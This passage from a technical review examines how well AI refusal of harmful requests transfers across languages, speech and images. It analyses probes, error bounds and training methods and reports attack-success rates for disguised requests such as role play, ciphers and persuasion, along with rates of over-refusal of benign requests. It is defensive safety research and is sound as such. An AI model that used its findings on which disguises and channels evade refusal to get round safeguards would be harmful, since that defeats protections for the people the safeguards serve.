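Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used this measure to predict how well English training would reduce toxic text in other languages. They trained several models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. In the smallest, mGPT, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average over 17 languages. They measured retrieval accuracy on 200 translated prompts and averaged it over the model's layers. This average had a correlation of 0.73 with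 the percentage fall in toxicity, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. With so few languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

In this early result, training taught the models to produce fewer toxic words when continuing a piece of text. This differs from refusal because the models didn't have to recognize a harmful request and decline it. In mGPT, much of the effect came from suppressing 36 neurons that promoted toxic words in several languages.

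The same paper notes that earlier studies found that refusal transferred poorly from English, even to Chinese. Retrieval accuracy depends on the model, the two languages and the sentences, so a developer can't use it to distinguish safety behaviors that will carry over between those languages from ones that won't. For refusal, it is more useful as a check on whether the model understands the language.

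### Alignment between speech and text

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, looked for a similar predictor for speech. They attached a speech encoder to four text models and trained each combination both by adjusting all the language model's weights and with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For each question, they averaged the activations over the recording and over the typed version, took the cosine similarity of the two averages at every layer, and averaged the similarities. They compared this average similarity with the overall gap, the model's score on typed questions minus its score on spoken ones.

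Cosine similarity explained 75% of the variance in the gap under LoRA but only 39% with full training. Xiang and colleagues also tried a finer measure, the Alignment Path Score, which matches each text token with the most similar speech vector and averages those similarities. It explained 81% of the variance under LoRA but was again weak with full training. The data points are successive checkpoints from a few training runs, so part of the correlation may reflect that both quantities improve during training.

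One of the five tests behind the overall score measures refusal of harmful requests. The published scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B under LoRA show that refusal doesn't follow the overall gap closely:

| Training steps | Overall gap (points) | Harmful refused: typed | Harmful refused: spoken | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33.5 | 88.1% | 32.2% | 55.9 |
| 4,000 | 23.3 | 84.4% | 59.4% | 25.1 |
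| 6,000 | 17.4 | 88.1% | 80.0% | 8.1 |
| 8,000 | 16.8 | 88.5% | 83.1% | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 15.6 | 88.1% | 84.4% | 3.7 |

Even a perfect forecast of the overall gap would have understated the loss of refusal at the first checkpoint by 22 points and overstated it at the last by 12. The test has no harmless requests, so some of the late improvement could come from the model refusing more speech in general.

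Changing the alignment also had mixed effects. Xiang and colleagues rotated the three worst-aligned speech vectors in each question to point the same way as the matching text tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on spoken questions rose from 45.8% to 49.2% after LoRA training but fell from 36.5% to 32.9% after full training.

### Similar activations that work differently

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that alignment isn't enough. It tested speech models on the same reasoning questions in typed and spoken form. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the two versions had similar activations in the middle layers, but the model answered 72.7% of typed questions correctly and only 59.9% of spoken ones. The difference appeared mainly in the last six of 28 layers, where the model favored the right answer less strongly in one version than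 in the other.

The size of the gap depended on the task. On puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy was 89.6% for text and 52.0% for speech, but on navigation questions it was 58.0% for both. A single alignment score for the model couldn't have predicted both results. Making the activations more alike could also lower accuracy, which fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when Hsu and colleagues shifted and rescaled the speech activations at the input layer to match the averages and spreads for text.

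These questions don't test refusal itself, which also depends on how later layers respond. Rodríguez and colleagues found a raised boundary with tools, and a change like that could leave the earlier activations perfectly aligned.

The similarity measure that Hsu and colleagues used, centered kernel alignment (CKA), also can't detect a constant offset between two sets of activations. CKA subtracts each set's average, then compares the pattern of similarities within one set with the pattern within the other, ignoring rotations. If a new channel added the same vector to every activation, CKA would still be 1, its maximum, even if the vector pushed every harmful request below the refusal boundary. Such an offset is one of the main failures a forecast needs to detect.

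CKA can predict how well the activations of separately trained models, such as an image model and a text model, can be matched without paired examples. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) found that CKA explained 69% of the variance in how well this matching worked across several scientific fields. But calculating CKA requires paired examples, and they describe prediction from unpaired data as an open problem. A developer can make pairs by recording or translating typed requests, but recordings from real users come without typed versions.

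### A bound based on overlap and complexity

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI, replaces the divergence in the error bound with two other quantities:

target error ≤ source error + α(1 − F) + βC + sampling term

F is the feature overlap rate. It is the share of a target activation's squared length that lies in the subspace occupied by source activations, averaged over target inputs. C is the effective task complexity. If the target consists of hidden subtasks with shares π₁ to π_K, C is the entropy π₁ log(1/π₁) + … + π_K log(1/π_K), which is highest when all shares are equal. The constants α and β depend on the classifier and the loss.

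Gao estimates both F and C without target labels. For F, Gao keeps the directions that account for 95% of the variance in source activations and projects the target activations onto them. For C, Gao sorts the target activations into clusters, one per possible label, and calculates the entropy of the cluster sizes.

Gao tested the language model BERT on six pairs of tasks, such as paraphrase detection and sentence similarity, and reports that F and C together explained 83% of the variance in target error. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, reportedly explained 9%.

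The paper's data don't support this comparison. Its listed values for the six pairs give an R² of 0.92 for Wasserstein distance, about the same as for F alone (0.94) and C alone (0.96). The complexity values are also doubtful. Two of the target tasks have two labels and therefore two clusters, so C can't exceed 1 even when measured in bits. But three of the four C values listed for these tasks are between 1.04 and 1.18.

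The proof also has a gap because it replaces √(1 − F) with 1 − F, which is smaller whenever F is between 0 and 1 (0.25 rather than 0.5 at F = 0.75). Gao describes the linear form as a simplification, but shrinking a term can make an upper bound invalid. Gao acknowledges that the complexity term is a heuristic addition. The bound also has no term corresponding to λ. It would give the same value for two targets with the same activations and opposite labels, and that value could be a valid bound for both only if it were at least one half.

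Feature overlap can underestimate or overestimate how well refusal transfers. Suppose source activations vary only along a harm axis, and an image request has a harm score of 3 and a channel marker of 4 on a second axis. Its overlap is 9/25, or 0.36, but a model that ignores the marker will refuse it just as it would a typed request with the same harm score. If a channel instead lowers every harm score by 2 and adds no marker, overlap is 1, but the model may stop refusing.

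### Probes outside their training data

Similarity measures treat all differences between activations alike, while a probe can detect harm specifically. A developer could train a probe on typed requests and apply it to the new channel. This works only if the probe has learned to detect harm rather than something that happened to accompany it in the typed requests.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful questions from ordinary instructions in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe was trained on ordinary instructions and one of two collections of harmful questions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. They report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new collections, though their detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on new benign prompts and 56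 to 99 points on new harmful ones.

Each new collection contained only harmful or only benign prompts, so neither accuracy figure can distinguish a badly placed threshold from lost separation. Putting two of the collections together gives a rough answer:

| Model and harmful training set | New benign prompts labeled harmful | New harmful prompts labeled harmful | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 41.7% | 0.9 |
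| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 15.2% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 16.7% | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.4% | −1.0 |

If only the threshold had been misplaced, d′ would have stayed above 4. In the last row, the probe flagged benign prompts as harmful more often than it flagged harmful prompts. These probes had therefore lost most of their ability to separate harmful from benign prompts, although the two test collections also differ in style.

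Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content and kept the grammar. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly and labeled the rest harmful. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions. The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes tended to label anything unfamiliar as benign, which happened to be correct here. But the low accuracy before paraphrasing is hard to explain if the probes detected harm.

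Three of the models did better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time. All of these tests used typed English, and a probe that fails on a new set of typed questions is a poor basis for forecasting refusal on images or prompts in Yoruba.

### Predicting the reply instead of the harm

Even a probe that detects harm perfectly doesn't predict refusal, because a model may recognize a harmful request and still comply. *Latent Safety Probes* tested probes for harmful requests and for unsafe replies in four models. The best probes averaged an AUROC of 0.98 for whether a request was harmful, but only 0.83 for whether the reply was unsafe. The requests in this test appeared in different wrappers, some of which made them look like part of an evaluation.

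In a second study, Li and colleagues trained new probes to predict whether a reply would be safe or unsafe, as labeled by a panel of judge models. The probes used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Unlike in the first study, they also kept different versions of the same request out of the test set. The AUROC was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.89 and 0.94 for the other three models. Among harmful requests alone, it was 0.97 for Llama, so the probe could predict which of them the model would answer.

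For example, Llama declined a request for a graphic description of domestic violence. The probe for harm scored the request at 0.998, and the probe for an unsafe reply scored it at 0.069. A developer who wants to forecast refusal should therefore train the probe on what the model did with each typed request rather than on whether the request was harmful.

There is no comparable evidence that reply probes work in a new channel. The second study tested them on new requests of the same kind, and Li and colleagues note that transfer to other sources still needs testing. In the first study, older probes scored near chance on requests that mixed English with another language. Adding ten languages to the harm probe's training data didn't help.

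David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, offer a partial remedy. They append a short instruction that asks the model to classify the request. They read the activation at the end of this instruction, then discard the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply. They tested this on 13 datasets, each time leaving one out of training. For nine datasets with malicious prompts, the instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUROC was already close to the maximum. Meaningless labels, A and B, worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the benefit seems to come from asking for a classification at all.

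David and Fomin say the method improves ranking but not calibration, so it doesn't help locate the refusal boundary. It also measures what the model represents when asked to classify a request. Bin Safi's multiple-choice test on rewritten text showed that models can often identify a request when asked but still fail to refuse it in an ordinary reply.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A different line of research, which doesn't deal with harm, studies how well a classifier's own outputs predict its accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites two earlier methods of this kind, both from 2022.

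Average thresholded confidence uses labeled source inputs to set a confidence threshold so that the share of source decisions below it equals the source error. The share of target decisions below the same threshold is the forecast of the target error. This assumes that a given level of confidence means the same thing in both domains.

That assumption fails in the earlier example with harm scores. Let confidence be the distance between a request's score and the boundary. On typed text the error is 6.7%, and 6.7% of scores lie within 0.25 of the boundary, so the threshold is 0.25. After the offset of 2, about 9% of scores lie that close to the boundary, so the method forecasts an error of about 9%, but the true error is 35%. Most of the harmful requests that the model now answers are far on the wrong side of the boundary, so the method counts them as confident and correct.

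The same confidence score can also correspond to lower accuracy on new datasets. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), 95% of the answers above a fixed confidence threshold were correct on familiar datasets, compared with 88% on six new ones. The new questions were also harder overall, and the data can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty. Forecasting refusal also requires choosing what to use as confidence. An obvious candidate is the probability of a refusal opener. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the probability of "I can't" predicted refusals by Llama 3.2 3B with an AUROC of only 0.76, although about 88% of its refusals used that phrase.

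The second method uses agreement between models. When researchers plot many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy on suitable scales, the points often lie close to a line. The rate at which pairs of models agree often follows the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a researcher can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate each model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Disagreement can also reveal errors that a model's confidence does not. In *FORUM* (2026), where models located objects in images, one model's confident predictions were right 85.0% of the time when the other models agreed and 33.3% of the time when they disagreed.

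This method is also a poor fit for refusal. If two models refuse every encoded request, they agree perfectly but are both wrong about every benign one. The linear relationship the method relies on may not hold either. The two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B refused typed requests at almost the same rates, but adding a blank image made one stricter and the other more lenient.

Neither method seems to have a published test on refusal in a new input channel. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* adds a measure of how evenly a model's predictions are spread over the classes. This measure could at least flag blanket refusal if the developer knows that the requests include both harmful and benign ones.

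### A procedure for forecasting

The evidence favors measuring the particular quantities that determine refusal over any general measure of similarity. A forecast can then proceed in six steps:

1. **Check comprehension.** Convert typed requests to the new channel and ask the model to restate them or choose their meaning. Forecast only for the requests it understands, and report the rest separately.
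2. **Locate benign requests.** Measure the positions of benign target requests along the refusal direction computed from typed text. Their average shows whether the channel moves activations in general.
3. **Estimate the boundary.** Push benign target activations along the direction until the model refuses, as Zhang and colleagues did with images, and add each request's starting position to its push.
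4. **Estimate separation.** Measure how much farther along the direction harmful target requests lie than benign ones. The requests should be new in every channel, and the benign ones should resemble the harmful ones.
5. **Predict both refusal rates.** Combine the positions, their spread and the boundary, and attach an interval that reflects how far earlier forecasts missed.
6. **Compare with real replies.** Send a small labeled sample and revise the forecast.

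The third step can't reuse the boundary from typed text. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports shifts in both directions, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that the boundary rose with tools in every model they tested. Pushing activations is an imperfect way to find the boundary, because a push can cause refusal for reasons unrelated to harm.

The best direction for the fourth step is the one that controls refusal, like the English direction in Ivanova's tests on Bashkir, even if a new probe could find another that separates the requests better.

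The procedure uses labels from the typed originals, so it is suitable for converted requests but not for unlabeled traffic from real users. Measuring activations takes less work than counting refusals and helps distinguish between an offset, a raised boundary and lost separation.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer adds speech to a model that refuses 93% of harmful typed requests and 7% of benign ones. On typed text, as in the earlier example, harmful requests average 3 along the refusal direction, benign ones average 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the boundary is 1.5. The developer records 200 harmful and 200 benign requests:

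| Step | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests understood | 180 harmful, 184 benign |
| 2 | Benign positions | Average −0.6, standard deviation 1 |
| 3 | Boundary, from pushing 40 benign requests | Median 1.8, standard deviation 0.5 |
| 4 | Harmful positions | Average 2.0, standard deviation 1 |

Speech has moved both groups toward the safe side, by 0.6 and 1.0, and raised the boundary by 0.3. The distance between the groups has shrunk from 3 to 2.6. If positions and boundaries vary independently and follow normal distributions, then

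predicted refusal rate = Φ[ (average position − boundary) / √(1² + 0.5²) ]

This gives a predicted refusal rate of Φ(0.2/1.12), or 57%, for harmful requests and Φ(−2.4/1.12), or 1.6%, for benign ones. The forecast is that the model will refuse far fewer harmful requests in speech than in typed text. The average harmful request was 1.5 beyond the boundary in typed text but is only 0.2 beyond it in speech. The shift common to both groups accounts for 0.6 of this 1.3 drop, weaker separation for 0.4, and the raised boundary for 0.3.

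Sampling error in the averages and the boundary alone gives an interval of 48% to 65% for harmful requests. The formula may also be wrong, since Zhang and colleagues' similar estimates for images were close in one round of tests and far off in another. If the developer's forecasts for earlier channels typically missed by 0.3 on the scale inside Φ, including this error widens the interval to 33% to 79% for harmful requests and 0.3% to 6.4% for benign ones.

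That still rules out the assumption that the model will refuse speech at the same 93% rate as text, but the developer can't tell from it whether the model will refuse most harmful recordings.

The developer now sends the model 100 new recordings, 50 harmful and 50 benign, all of which it understands. The model refuses 19 of the harmful recordings, or 38%, and one of the benign ones. Weighting the forecast and the sample by their precision gives a revised estimate of 43% for harmful requests, with an interval of 31% to 55%. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) covers the general problem of combining a few labels with many unlabeled examples.

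In this calculation, the forecast carries about as much weight as 16 more labeled harmful requests, so the 50 real replies count about three times as much. If the typical error of earlier forecasts were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the forecast would carry as much weight as about 70 requests. The procedure's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts have been in other channels, and for refusal there are still very few such forecasts.

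## Training models so that refusal transfers

A training method that lowers one term of the error bound also tests the theory. If reducing the divergence without any target labels restores refusal, the divergence had probably weakened it. Most methods change several things at once, so they rarely test one term alone. MMAligner, for example, restored refusal of image requests, but it was trained on labeled image requests, so its success doesn't show which term had weakened refusal. A method can also appear to work because the model has started refusing everything, and several of the studies below didn't check for this.

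### Matching activations between languages

The most direct attempt to reduce the divergence is DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025). DIAL trains a reward model on pairs of better and worse replies in the source language and unlabeled replies in the target language. The reward model scores replies and can then guide the training of a chat model.

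A language model turns each prompt and reply into an activation. Two small networks read this activation, a reward head that computes the score r and a critic that compares the two languages. Training repeats three steps:

1. The critic learns a function whose average is as high as possible on source activations and as low as possible on target ones, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1. The difference between the averages estimates the Wasserstein distance W between the two sets of activations.
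2. The language model adjusts its activations to reduce W.
3. The language model and reward head minimize −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) on source pairs, where y⁺ is the better reply, y⁻ the worse one and σ the logistic function. This keeps good and bad replies apart while the languages move together.

The proxy distance stays at its maximum until the two channels begin to overlap, but W falls as soon as they move closer, which gives the model a training signal.

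Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on Reddit answers, with English as the source and machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese as targets. Averaged over three forums and three languages, the reward models picked the answer that readers preferred this often:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English preferences | 62% |
| English preferences, plus practice at predicting target-language text | 62% |
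| English preferences, plus matched activations (DIAL) | 66% |
| Target-language preferences | 66% |
| English and target-language preferences | 68% |

DIAL did as well as training on target labels, and exposure to target text alone didn't help. This is good evidence that the difference between the activations caused most of the loss. However, the loss was only four points on a task where guessing scores 50%.

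The theorem behind DIAL has no joint error:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

Here K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change. The theorem's bound can't always hold for the activations that DIAL matches, because they can have opposite labels in the two languages, as in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample. The theorem defines the source error as the average of σ(worse score − better score), so if the better source replies score 2 above the worse ones, the source error is 0.12. If the labels are swapped in the target, the target error is 0.88, although W is 0 and the theorem would limit it to 0.12. A small λ would rule this case out.

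Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with a toy task, picking the odd one out. If the source sets contain fruit and one vegetable, and the target sets contain vegetables and one fruit, the rule "not fruit" always gives the right answer on the source sets but fails on the target sets. Matching doesn't exclude this rule, so they suggest using more varied target data.

Unequal shares of harmful requests in the source and target data could cause the same trouble for refusal, as the lower bound on invariant representations implies. Suppose 5% of source prompts and half of the unlabeled target prompts are harmful, and harmful and benign source prompts don't overlap. After perfect matching, only 5% of target prompts can lie among the harmful source prompts, so at least 90% of the harmful target prompts must lie among benign ones, where the model answers. If instead half of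 the source prompts and 5% of the target prompts were harmful, at least 47% of benign target prompts would lie among harmful source prompts, where the model refuses. The Reddit test avoided this problem because half of the replies in every language were the preferred ones.

In DIAL's one test on refusal, Wu and Choudhury kept adapting the reward model to a chat model's replies as reinforcement learning changed them. On XSTest, the chat model learned more quickly when to comply and when to refuse, and it did better on held-out prompts. The test didn't involve a new input channel, though. Wu and Choudhury plotted a single accuracy for both decisions, so the refusal rate on benign requests is unknown.

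### Reasoning before refusing

Refusal training usually teaches a short, fixed reply. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reply is so easy to learn that models rely on shortcuts in the training prompts. It proposes an alternative, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, which trains the model to reason about a request before answering.

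They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful instructions, with either direct refusals or reasoned ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that still got an unsafe reply. Plain requests resembled the training data, and the other four kinds were disguised in ways that the data did not include:

| Kind of request | Direct refusal, one reply | Direct refusal, best of 64 replies | Reasoning, one reply |
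|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Role play | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Cipher | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Reworded | 50.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasive | 92.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

The middle column counts a request as a failure only if all 64 sampled replies were unsafe. Counting this way lowered the average failure rate on the disguised requests from 61% to 18%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety but that refusal training doesn't bring it out consistently.

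This measure is lenient. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being safe, at least one of 64 will be safe 96% of the time, so a model that almost always complies would look almost perfectly safe. Some of the safe replies may also have been garbled or off topic. The result shows that refusals remain possible for most disguised requests, which is weaker than showing that the model detects that they are harmful.

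Wang and colleagues use the error bound to explain the failures. In their two-dimensional plot of activations, disguised requests lay among the helpful instructions, away from plain harmful requests. In their view, refusal training leaves the divergence too large. But harmful target requests that lie among benign source requests are a sign of conditional shift, which raises λ for any rule based on those two dimensions.

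Their results are evidence against the source error as the cause. An earlier version of the direct-refusal model had learned from only 800 harmful requests and 2,500 helpful ones. The later version's larger dataset reduced failures on plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but failures rose on three of the four kinds of disguised request. The larger dataset contained a smaller share of harmful requests, which may have contributed to the rise.

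GPT-4o produced the reasoning data by following written guidelines to work in steps, rate the safety of its reasoning, and take the rating into account in its final answer. A filter kept only reasoning that followed the guidelines and ended in refusal. The model being trained received the requests without the guidelines, so it had to learn the procedure itself.

In a smaller experiment, step-by-step reasoning alone barely reduced failures on role-play requests, from 31.5% with direct refusals to 30.0%. Adding the safety ratings reduced them to 11.0%, and making the answer depend on the ratings reduced them to 4.5%. In one published example, a model gave its own reasoning the lowest possible safety rating and then answered anyway. Part of the gain therefore came from connecting the model's recognition of harm to its decision whether to answer, which the divergence between inputs doesn't describe.

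Methods other than reasoning can also produce this kind of transfer. On Llama 3 8B, two methods that train a model's internal activations, LAT and RR, had failure rates of 2% to 4% on the reworded and persuasive requests, compared with 6% and 26% for reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that average scores on coding, math and tool use rose slightly with their method, but they didn't measure refusals of benign requests that resemble harmful ones.

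### Labels from a stronger model

A developer without target labels can ask a stronger model to supply them, a technique called pseudo-labeling. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested it on summaries and advice in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They didn't measure refusal of harmful or benign requests.

For summaries, the source was Reddit posts and the target was news articles. A judge model compared each summary with one written by a person. These are the percentages of comparisons that Llama 3.1 8B won after supervised fine-tuning:

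| Training data | Reddit (source) | News (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Source summaries | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Target summaries by people | 66.2 | 54.9 |
| Source and target summaries | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| Target summaries by a 70-billion-parameter model | 95.7 | 83.4 |

The first column suggests that much of the apparent improvement in transfer from pseudo-labels came from imitating a better writer. Training on the larger model's news summaries also raised the win rate on Reddit posts by 36 points, although the new data contained no Reddit posts. The gap between source and target was still 12 points, compared with 24 for source training and 4 for the mixture.

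For preference training, Karouzos and colleagues also assumed that the larger model's summary was always better than the person's, and labeled it that way without comparing the two. The trained models' summaries lost most of their variety, with a measure of variety in meaning falling to about 0.06, compared with 0.30 for the mixture.

The triangle inequality shows what this means for refusal:

student's target error ≤ disagreement with the teacher on target inputs + teacher's target error

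Matching the teacher more closely reduces only the first term. If the teacher refuses every encoded request, or answers harmful requests in Yoruba, the student would learn to do the same. Safety Reasoning with Guidelines also depends on a stronger model as the teacher, but uses it only on source requests, where its refusals are more reliable. Developers can get the same advantage in a new language by having the teacher respond in English and then translating the request and the refusal.

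### Training on several conditions at once

A developer can broaden the training data instead of adapting the model to one target kind of input, but adding more plain text is not always enough. The successive stages of Tülu 3's training raised the harm gap about equally in plain and encoded text, so the gap remained smaller in encoded text.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on one kind of disguised request with training on three. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper's training method, RASA, looks for experts that are more active when a disguised request succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request. It trains those experts to refuse, then trains the router to treat the two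 versions alike.

The table gives the percentage of harmless replies to disguised requests of kinds A, B and C, and the percentage of benign XSTest requests that the models refused:

| Trained on | OLMoE: A / B / C | OLMoE: benign refused | Qwen3-30B: A / B / C | Qwen3-30B: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47 / 10 / 24 | 17 | 4 / 4 / 9 | 5 |
| A | 100 / 18 / 20 | 12 | 100 / 50 / 18 | 12 |
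| B | 38 / 100 / 16 | 12 | 2 / 100 / 19 | 9 |
| C | 39 / 58 / 100 | 24 | 0 / 6 / 100 | 16 |
| All three | 100 / 100 / 98 | 24 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 24 |

Liang and colleagues write that protection carries over to kinds of disguise not used in training. This happened in a few cases, such as from C to B in OLMoE, but on average the untrained kinds improved by only 5 points in OLMoE and 10 in Qwen3. They trained the mixed version on every kind in the table, so its high scores show wide coverage rather than transfer. To test transfer, they would need to train on two kinds and test on the third.

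Transfer to new topics was much better. On a separate set of harmful topics, OLMoE's mixed version gave harmless replies to 87–99% of requests, depending on the disguise. Refusal learned in one form thus seems to transfer more easily to new topics than to new forms. But the mixture also raised Qwen3's refusal rate on benign requests from 5% to 24%.

The same study gives a direct example of a shortcut. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, OLMoE gave harmless replies to at least 99% of disguised requests. Liang and colleagues then made the router send each request to the experts it would have used before training, and the rate fell to 54–61%. With RASA, it stayed at 94% or higher. Ordinary fine-tuning had achieved its very low source error partly by sending harmful requests to experts that already refused, so the model's safety depended on the route. Fine-tuning all the weights also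 made the models refuse 50–97% of benign XSTest requests.

### Refusal training in many languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They retrained these models on pairs of replies to harmful requests, always preferring the refusal, with 2,889 pairs per language. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies in six widely used European languages, including English, and in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

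| Training languages | 8B: first six | 8B: other six | 70B: first six | 70B: other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| First six | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only on English is not enough. That is true of the larger model, which still gave unsafe replies to 19.8% of Slovenian requests after such training. But English training alone removed most of the unsafe replies in every language, and in the smaller model it worked better on the last six languages than training on all twelve. However, the smaller model often replied in the wrong language afterward, which a count of unsafe replies doesn't measure.

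When the 8B model was trained on one language at a time, refusal transferred much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. After English training, 6.2% of its replies to Latvian requests were unsafe, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training. After Latvian training, 35.0% of its replies to English requests were unsafe. A symmetric divergence can't explain this pattern, just as it can't explain the results from Son and colleagues' probes. Llama had originally learned most about refusing in English, so English examples may reactivate more of its original refusal mechanism.

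None of the training pairs contained a benign request, so a model that refused everything would have fit the data perfectly. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't report refusals of benign requests. Scores on a multilingual multiple-choice exam stayed about the same, but such questions seldom prompt a refusal. They also graded replies to 50 harmless prompts per language, but only for fluency and grammar, and a well-written refusal could score highly on both.

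*Who Bridges Safety?*, by Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), tests whether languages share a mechanism that training can strengthen. The method first finds neurons that contribute to refusing harmful requests but matter less for benign ones. It then links neurons in neighboring layers if they tend to be active together or if changing one changes the other. These links form a "safety pathway", and the parts common to English and another language form a shared pathway.

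Silencing the shared pathways raised Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe replies on one multilingual test from 31.4% to 52.7%. Silencing equally many random neurons had almost no effect. Miao and colleagues then trained only the neurons on the English pathway, using English refusals and their translations. Their analysis starts from the change in the target loss after a small training step:

change in target loss ≈ −η (g_T · g_S + α ‖g_T‖²)

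Here η is the step size, g_S and g_T are the gradients of the English and target-language losses on the shared pathway, and α is the weight of target-language examples. Without such examples, α is 0, and English training helps the target language only if the two gradients point in similar directions. This condition is more specific than a small divergence, because two languages can have very different activations and still benefit from the same change in weights. Calculating g_T requires examples of correct refusals in the target language, so the researchers instead compared how harmful requests change the activity of the shared neurons in each language. They found more agreement than for random neurons.

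The most relevant experiment left one language out of training at a time. In Gemma 2 9B, unsafe replies in the five omitted languages fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on one test and from 10.1% to 3.9% on another. Training Gemma on English alone also reduced unsafe replies on the second test, from 12.3% to 3.9%, over a different set of languages that included English. Refusal therefore transferred without labels in the target languages, as one would expect if the languages already share a mechanism.

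It is less clear how much the choice of neurons mattered. Training the selected neurons, which hold 0.46% of Gemma's weights, lowered unsafe replies on the second test from 10.9% to 2.5%, while training random neurons lowered them to 9.6%. LoRA, which ignores the pathways, also reached 2.5% but trained more weights. Unlike most work in this area, the study measured refusals of benign requests. On XSTest, these fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B.

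### Rewriting the request in plain English

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and convert the request. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) propose this in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. A model first restates the input as a plain English instruction, and the chat model responds to that version. If the chat model refuses, the user receives the refusal. If it complies, the system discards the reply and the chat model answers the original input.

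This moves the target to the source, so it tests the divergence without changing any weights. Broomfield and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o with the two image formats in which the model had failed most often:

| System | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| Rewriting check alone | 14% | 6% |
| Rewriting check, then GPT-4o | 6% | 17% |
| NeMo Guardrails, then GPT-4o | 7% | 42% |

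The second row is the fairest test of the theory, and it supports the view that the image format caused most of the failures. GPT-4o refused these requests much more reliably when their content was typed in English, and it also refused fewer benign requests. The full system's 6% is consistent with two checks that fail independently, since 0.44 × 0.14 is about 0.06. A second check can only add refusals, which explains the rise in benign refusals from 13% to 17%.

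The method assumes that the English version keeps everything that makes a request harmful or harmless. That version can leave out a speaker's voice, an object in a picture or a word's second meaning. Broomfield and colleagues didn't measure how often the assumption was true.

Rewriting can also change the quality of ordinary answers if the system replies to the English version and translates the reply back. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that this improved fluency and correctness for small Llama models in the less widely used languages, but slightly reduced both in the others. Answering the original input, as Broomfield and colleagues' system does, avoids this loss but requires extra model calls. It also allows details missing from the rewritten version to affect the answer without being checked for safety.
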